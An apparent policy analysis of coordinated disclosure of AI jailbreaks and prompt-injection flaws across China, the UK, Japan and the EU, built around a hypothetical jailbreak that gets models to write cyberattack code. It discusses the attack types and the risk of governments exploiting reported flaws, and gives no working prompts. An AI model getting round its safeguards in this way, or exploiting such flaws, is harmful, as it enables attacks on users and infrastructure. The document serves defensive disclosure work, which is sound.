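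Defenders may need more time to prepare than secrecy can give them. Suppose electricity companies need 12 months to protect their networks against a new kind of attack, but freely available models will be able to carry it out six months from now. Hiding the danger for a year would leave the slower companies unprepared and unaware for the last six months. The coordinator should warn the most exposed companies at once and tell the public well before the six months are up, which would help the remaining companies justify the cost of urgent repairs. A vaccine against a biological threat could take much longer, so the public warning would have to come out before the vaccine was ready. After the warning, the test items and the elicitation method could stay restricted to evaluators and defenders who can show why they need them.

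## Reporting between countries

Warning the right people becomes harder when the finder, the developer and the defenders are subject to different laws. Suppose institutes in London, Tokyo and Beijing find the same jailbreak, which gets both a US developer's closed model and a Chinese developer's open-weight model to write working code for cyberattacks. London confirms the jailbreak on 1 March, Tokyo on 10 March and Beijing on 20 March, and none of them knows about the others' findings.

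All three evaluators have good reason to tell both developers about the flaw. The US developer can change its safeguards for everyone, and the Chinese developer can correct its next release and warn the companies that host its model. But Chinese law may forbid the Beijing institute from telling the other two, and a report to the Chinese developer may reach the Chinese government within two days.

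### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 China's industry ministry (MIIT), internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on security flaws in "network products", which took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that these products include hardware and software. A company that provides a network product must report the product's flaws to MIIT's platform within two days. It must also repair the flaws promptly and tell users how to install any fix they need to install themselves. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rules as part of China's legal framework.

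A coding assistant that contains a model is a software product, so the rules should cover it. It is less clear whether they cover model parameters alone, or whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw. A cautious Chinese developer would probably report such problems anyway, because the fine can reach 500,000 yuan. The rules are based on the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to networks within China, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They therefore probably do not cover the US developer if it offers no service there.

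Companies in China that host the open-weight model also have duties. The law firm Garrigues, in *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, notes that anyone who owns or manages a network counts as a "network operator". Operators must keep a channel open for reports and promptly repair flaws in their systems, but Duan and Xie don't list the two-day filing among the operators' duties.

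Accounts differ on whether a finder must also report to the ministry. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) describes a duty to report any flaw discovered in China. The lawyers Duan and Xie list reporting to the government only among the activities that the rules encourage, and Article 6 also uses the word "encourages" in the translation in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The lawyers' reading is closer to the text, but a Chinese finder may not feel free to rely on it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites a news report that regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud for failing to report the Log4j flaw, which was in somebody else's software.

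The rules on sharing are stricter. An organisation that looks for flaws may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's provider. If the rules cover jailbreaks, the Beijing institute can report one to the US developer, but it can't tell evaluators in London or Tokyo, or a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC, until somebody publishes the details.

The Beijing institute doesn't control the publication date either. It must wait until the provider has acted to repair the flaw. If it thinks the public needs to know sooner, it has to assess the flaw jointly with the provider and report to two ministries, which handle publication. It also needs police approval to publish during major national events. With open-weight models, nobody can repair the copies already in use, so officials could argue that the institute may never publish, though a corrected release would probably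 satisfy the repair requirement.

### Early access for governments

According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a provider's filing must give the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The ministry's platform passes filings to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has access to CNCERT/CC's own database. An intelligence officer could therefore read about a flaw before a patch exists.

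The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further and states that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The evidence that the two-day rule itself contributes to attacks is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the rule a "likely" cause. The Strategist relied on the same report when it concluded that the feared stockpiling had probably happened. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

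Cary and Del Rosso have firmer evidence about a separate programme in which 151 security companies supply the security ministry with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They think the ministry almost certainly considers these flaws for use in attacks. It is therefore reasonable to expect officials to look at filings under the two-day rule the same way.

The US government, like China's, may hear of a flaw early. It uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says that this process generally favours disclosure, though Recorded Future sells security services and is not a neutral judge. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, and will share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. The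 main legal difference is that Chinese providers must report flaws, whereas Anthropic volunteered to.

A jailbreak is also less useful to an intelligence service than a secret flaw in an operating system. The Chinese government gains little from a jailbreak of the open-weight model, because it can remove the model's refusals itself. A jailbreak of the US model could be more useful if that model is better at cyberattacks, but anyone using it would have to go through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, ban accounts and fix the weakness. The fear that a government would exploit a reported flaw is better founded for prompt injection, because a government that learned of an unfixed flaw in a popular email assistant could use it to read other people's messages.

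### Testing and reporting from London

The London institute has no comparable duty to report its finding to a ministry, though as a government body it would normally tell colleagues at the NCSC. It can send the jailbreak to both developers, to Tokyo and to a coordinator, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

Computer-misuse law matters more for independent testers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. Someone who downloads the Chinese model can attack it on their own machine, but attacking the US model involves accessing the developer's servers. The London institute is safe if the developer has agreed to the test, but an independent researcher whose account terms forbid jailbreaking can be less sure that their access is authorised.

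The Act also covers people who supply a program or data that they believe is likely to be used in a computer offence. Sending a working prompt to the developer so that it can fix the model should be low risk, but posting the prompt on a criminal forum would be riskier.

Security researchers have long asked the UK Parliament for a legal defence for good-faith work. The proposal under discussion in July 2026 covered only a small part of professional testing and excluded bug-bounty hunting, according to *Policy Pulse*. An amendment calling for a review of such a defence was before the House of Lords when committee work on a cybersecurity bill began on 1 September, but its outcome was not yet known when *Policy Pulse* reported on it. Australian law has similar offences for possessing and supplying data but no research defence, and no reform is under way.

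US law can also apply, because the closed model may run on American servers. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has analysed a dispute in which Amazon objects to an AI agent that logs in to customers' accounts with their passwords. According to *Policy Pulse*, Kerr thinks an agent acting for an account holder should have the same authorisation as that person, but he considers the law unsettled. How this legal question is resolved could affect evaluators who let an agent run thousands of tests through an ordinary account. Written permission from the developer would remove most of the doubt.

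### Japan's division of labour

Japan has a standing partnership for handling software flaws. A finder reports to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-backed body, which checks the report. JPCERT/CC, a coordinator, then contacts the affected developers and arranges publication with them. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of IPA, so an evaluator there who found a software flaw would already work for the organisation that receives such reports.

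The rules behind the partnership come from Japan's economy ministry, METI. Its *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程* (2017), amended in June 2024, recommends conduct but does not impose duties. The rules cover general-purpose software products, hardware that contains them, and systems that run on particular websites. They define a vulnerability in terms of attacks such as viruses and unauthorised access.

An email assistant with a prompt injection flaw fits these definitions fairly well, but a jailbreak of a bare model fits poorly because it can be used without breaking into anything. Recommendations don't prevent JPCERT/CC from helping with a jailbreak anyway, but the Tokyo institute would be wise to ask whether it will. The institute can also write to the developers itself and share the finding with London.

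### European duties and the products they cover

None of the three institutes is in the European Union, but suppose a company in Lyon sells an email assistant built on the Chinese model. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to ENISA and to a national computer emergency team that acts as coordinator.

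The London institute's discovery would not by itself start the 24-hour clock because, unlike the Chinese rule, the European duty applies only once attackers are exploiting the flaw. By the time a European manufacturer has to report, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so the report gives a government less of a secret. Even so, in 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that the planned European duty would give governments a store of unpatched flaws.

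The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which would include the Lyon company's assistant if the company sold it as software. The Act also covers online processing that a product needs to work, so a closed model behind a phone app could be covered as part of that app. It is doubtful whether model parameters alone qualify, because the Act defines software as computer code. Free open-source software is largely exempt if nobody sells it commercially.

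The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, requires each member state to name a national coordinator, whom finders can approach for help. But *Policy Pulse* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission took France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain to court for failing to put the whole directive into national law, almost two years after the deadline. A country can have a working coordinator without the new legislation, but finders can't assume they will get the same help or legal protection everywhere.

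The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models directly, and its safety chapter concerns the most capable ones. Developers that sign the code promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with deadlines ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A jailbreak found in a laboratory isn't a serious incident if it has harmed nobody.

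The code's terms on outside evaluators are more useful to the three institutes. A developer that signs the code promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure procedure. That procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, although the developer can ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk. This exception could easily apply to a working jailbreak for cyberattacks, but less easily to a general description of one.

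| Rule | Does it cover the model itself? | Does it cover a product containing the model? | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Unclear | Yes | The provider learns of a flaw |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Doubtful for parameters alone | Yes, if sold in the EU | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the most capable models of signatories | Only through the model | The developer learns of a serious incident |
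| Japan's handling rules | Unclear | Yes | Nothing, because reporting is voluntary |

### Export controls and confidentiality agreements

Export controls can interrupt a disclosure after the first report. If the US government barred foreign nationals from using the US model on 5 March, as it once did with Fable 5, the London evaluators could still explain the jailbreak to the US developer, because they would be sending information into the United States. But they could no longer test the fix. The Tokyo evaluators, who would otherwise have made their own discovery five days later, might never make it. The developer's foreign engineers might also be unable to reproduce the flaw, unless the order exempted employees.

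Restrictions on particular organisations damage reporting more slowly. The US Entity List names foreign bodies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. Cary and Del Rosso, drawing on the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), say that listed firms reported significantly fewer flaws after they were listed. Chinese teams had been among the most productive finders, so foreign software companies lost a valuable source of reports. A listing does not necessarily forbid a Chinese institute to report a jailbreak to a US developer, but the developer's lawyers may be unsure how much its engineers can say in reply.

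Governments have dealt with a similar problem for software. In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that includes the United States, Britain and Japan, exempted vulnerability disclosure from their controls on technology for intrusion software. An order restricting access to an AI model could similarly exempt evaluators who are reporting a flaw or checking its repair. China is not a member of the arrangement, so the exemption would not loosen China's own limits.

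Confidentiality agreements can stop a report even where the law allows it. If London found the jailbreak using classifier scores or other confidential information from the US developer, it may need that company's permission to tell the Chinese developer, Tokyo or a coordinator. London has more freedom if it can show it found the jailbreak on the open-weight copy first. Evaluators should therefore record which model they broke first and what confidential information they had at the time.

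Agreements between evaluators and developers also determine which governments learn about a flaw. When Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before release, *Policy Pulse* remarked that AISI had privileged access while CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, did not. If an agreement let AISI warn only OpenAI, American defenders would depend on the company to tell them. A better agreement would name the developers, coordinators and agencies that AISI may warn, and set a date after which it no longer needs the developer's consent to share the flaw.

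### What the institutes' network does with flaws

The UK and Japan could compare findings through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK became coordinator when the network was renamed, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

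The network held joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the July exercise on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

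These exercises were mainly about method. UK AISI describes the aim of the third as building common practices for testing agents. This helps with disclosure because two institutes that test in the same way can more easily tell whether they have found the same flaw. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* announces that the network published reports on both 2025 exercises. Common testing methods don't settle how to handle the flaws found, and the announcements don't set out a common embargo, a list of developer contacts or a rule for duplicate findings. Members may have agreed on all three in private, and an outside finder would benefit from knowing if they have.

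Any such agreement would have to account for the members' different roles. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). It also enforces EU law on general-purpose models. A developer whose model fails a joint test may therefore have disclosed the failure to its regulator, whereas a report from an ordinary institute would not have that effect. The network could reassure developers by stating in advance which members see raw findings and whether those members may use them for enforcement.

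### Who hears first

The three institutes have different freedom to act on what they find, assuming that China's rules cover the jailbreak.

| Institute | Legal duty to report | Whom it may tell before publication | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | None to outsiders | Both developers, Tokyo and coordinators | Any agreement with the US developer |
| Tokyo | None, because Japan's rules are recommendations | Both developers, London, IPA and JPCERT/CC | Any agreement with a developer |
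| Beijing | Probably none, though the rules encourage a filing | Both developers and the Chinese authorities | No unpublished details to other foreign bodies |

London should send the full jailbreak to the US developer on 1 March. If it also sends the working prompt to the Chinese developer that day, the Chinese government may have it by 3 March, when the US developer has probably not finished its repair. London could instead tell the Chinese developer immediately that a serious jailbreak exists, then send the prompt once the US model has a first defence, or by 15 March at the latest. The wait would leave hosting companies without a filter for up to two weeks, but it would do little other harm because the Chinese developer can't repair existing copies.

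Chinese developers would fairly object if London held back every report in this way. London delays a report because the prompt threatens a service that someone can still repair, so it should apply the same rule to everyone. If the jailbreak also worked on a closed Chinese model, and a US company had promised to pass reports to its government, London should be just as careful about sending the prompt to the US company. London has no reason to delay reporting a jailbreak that works only on the Chinese open-weight model.

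Tokyo should contact the US developer on 10 March and can ask London whether it has seen anything similar. Beijing should write to both developers on 20 March. If the rules apply, the Chinese developer must have filed with the ministry by then, so Beijing's report will add little.

By this point only the two developers have heard from all three finders. Since the Beijing team can't lawfully share its findings with the other two, the developers have to identify duplicates. Each should tell a later finder the date of the first report and the planned publication date, without saying who sent it. A long embargo is also riskier now that a third team has found the jailbreak.

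Publication dates conflict if the institutes don't count from the same day. If each institute allows 45 days from its own report, London will publish on 15 April, while Tokyo expects no publication until 24 April and Beijing until 4 May. The simplest rule is to count from the first report, so that everyone has the same date of 15 April. Once London publishes, Beijing can also discuss the published details with foreign colleagues.

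### Four ways to make reporting easier

Telling every developer at the same time is easy to explain and prevents one company from gaining an advantage over its competitors. It works well when all the developers run closed models and can start repairs that day. In the three-institute case, it starts the two-day period in China before the US repair is ready. The institutes could still warn all the developers at once and stagger only the release of the working prompts.

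A lead coordinator for each finding would prevent institutes in London and Tokyo from sending different deadlines to the same company. The institute that reported first could lead by default and hand over if it has a conflict of interest or lacks contacts. This arrangement is harder to extend to China, because evaluators there can't share unpublished details with a lead outside the country. A Chinese lead could receive reports from every country, but few US developers would want a body under the Chinese government to hold a working attack on their models. China could solve much of this with a small change, extending its exception for foreign providers to a short list of foreign coordinators. Until then, a case may need one lead in China and one outside, with the developers keeping the two leads' dates consistent.

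Institutes can often warn each other about a jailbreak without sharing the prompt that produces it. An institute in London could tell one in Tokyo the type of harm, the models and versions affected, the success rate and roughly how the method works. That would usually be enough to suspect that both had found the same flaw, though not to prove it. They could settle the question by checking whether the same fix stops both jailbreaks. An institute in Beijing would gain less from this approach, because even a description without a prompt may count as unpublished information.

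Every such report also needs to state whether a deadline has started, who else has the flaws and whom to ask about an embargo. *Policy Pulse* complained that the maintainers of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual computers, could not tell any of this from a report of flaws found by an OpenAI model. A single cover page with this information would take almost no effort to add and would help even if governments never agreed on anything else.

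The fourth remedy is for developers to recognise one another's safe harbours, so that a researcher no longer needs a separate promise from each. The disclosure project disclose.io already offers a standard safe harbour text that companies can adopt. If developers in the United States, Europe and China all adopted it and stated that it covered model testing, a researcher in Tokyo would need to read only one set of conditions. Permission from the computer's owner also weakens a computer-misuse case against the researcher in most countries, because those laws generally depend on whether access was authorised.

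But a company can't waive a criminal law or promise what its government will do. It also can't lift an export order or China's limit on disclosing flaws to foreigners. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the Beijing institute may have reached the US model through a reseller, in breach of the terms on which any safe harbour depends. A developer that wants jailbreak reports from every country could promise to accept such a report and take no action over the account used to find the jailbreak.
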